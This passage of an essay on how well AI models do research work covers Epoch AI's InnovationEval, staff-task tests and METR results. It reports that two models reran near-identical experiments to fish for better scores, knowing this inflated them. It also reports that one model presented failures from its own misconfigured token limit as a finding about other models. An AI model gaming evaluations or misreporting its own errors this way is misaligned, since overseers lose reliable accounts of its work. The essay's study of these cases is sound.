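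In a system like that, a program makes most of the choice of strategy, and does so after the attempts. People also choose, at least by deciding which problem is worth attacking. Working out how much of the choosing the model did would require a record of which approaches it tried, which it dropped by itself, and what the surrounding software or staff told it to do next. The correctness of the Yang–Mills proof is impressive evidence of what the whole system can do, but without such a record it is poor evidence of the model's own ability to choose a strategy.

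### Inventing a method that already exists

A fuller record exists for InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI that Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The model must invent a training technique that matches the gains in a recent paper it has never seen. That paper introduced SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The training data of the two main models ended too early to include the paper, so InnovationEval is close to a clean test of the argument about coverage.

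GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol improved slightly on the starting point, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and at similar running times the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

Both models then reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will show an apparent gain of about 1.5 points. The models' monitoring was good enough to detect that the reruns would inflate their scores, but they went ahead anyway.

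Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, probably because its version didn't yet work. Switching away from a failing approach is usually sensible, but here the strategy was right and the fault seems to have been in the execution.

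InnovationEval has used only one target paper, which sets a high bar because researchers publish the ideas that work. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably gain nothing either, so 15% of a published method's gain may not be far below what a typical researcher would manage in one try. But the models in InnovationEval did fall back on known methods when the problem called for a new one.

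### Real work at a research group

Epoch AI has also given models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

In a similar test a month earlier, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs never returned an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models, whereas a researcher would normally suspect the set-up first. The models tested could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They generally did better at coding and data analysis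 than at tasks that depend on judgement, and even the two top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met only 65% of the grading criteria on average.

The same generation of systems can prove a major theorem and misread a botched pilot study. The usual explanation is that proofs can be checked. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark, and the model can make many attempts and keep the one that passes. Neither method works well for choosing a research question. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes this argument about writing, where it is hard to say what counts as better and therefore hard to train a model to improve.

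Checkability probably explains much of the difference, but how quickly and reliably results can be checked also matters. Models failed on InnovationEval even though it had a numerical score. Each experiment took GPU time, and the scores were noisy enough for a useless method to look useful. Lean checks proofs exactly and with little compute. This makes it practical to search through thousands of weak ideas, which would be hopeless if each one needed a long training run.

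Models have also done badly at some easily checked tasks. In February 2026, for the same article, Epoch AI's researcher asked agents to copy a finished post from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. Anyone could check the result by comparing two pages. One agent got stuck on copying the text, and another copied the text but made up the footnotes. A checkable answer makes it possible to train models on a task, but the training still has to be done, and these agents probably lacked practice at using a computer. Models have since improved at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

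Checkable tasks also tend to be well defined and to need less knowledge of what a particular employer wants, so comparing proofs with office work can't separate the effects of these differences. A better comparison would keep the task the same and vary the feedback. For instance, one group of models could submit each draft to an expert for a score, while another group judged its own drafts.

Models are also improving at tasks without a clear check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included several such tasks in the tests behind Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology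 Review. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.
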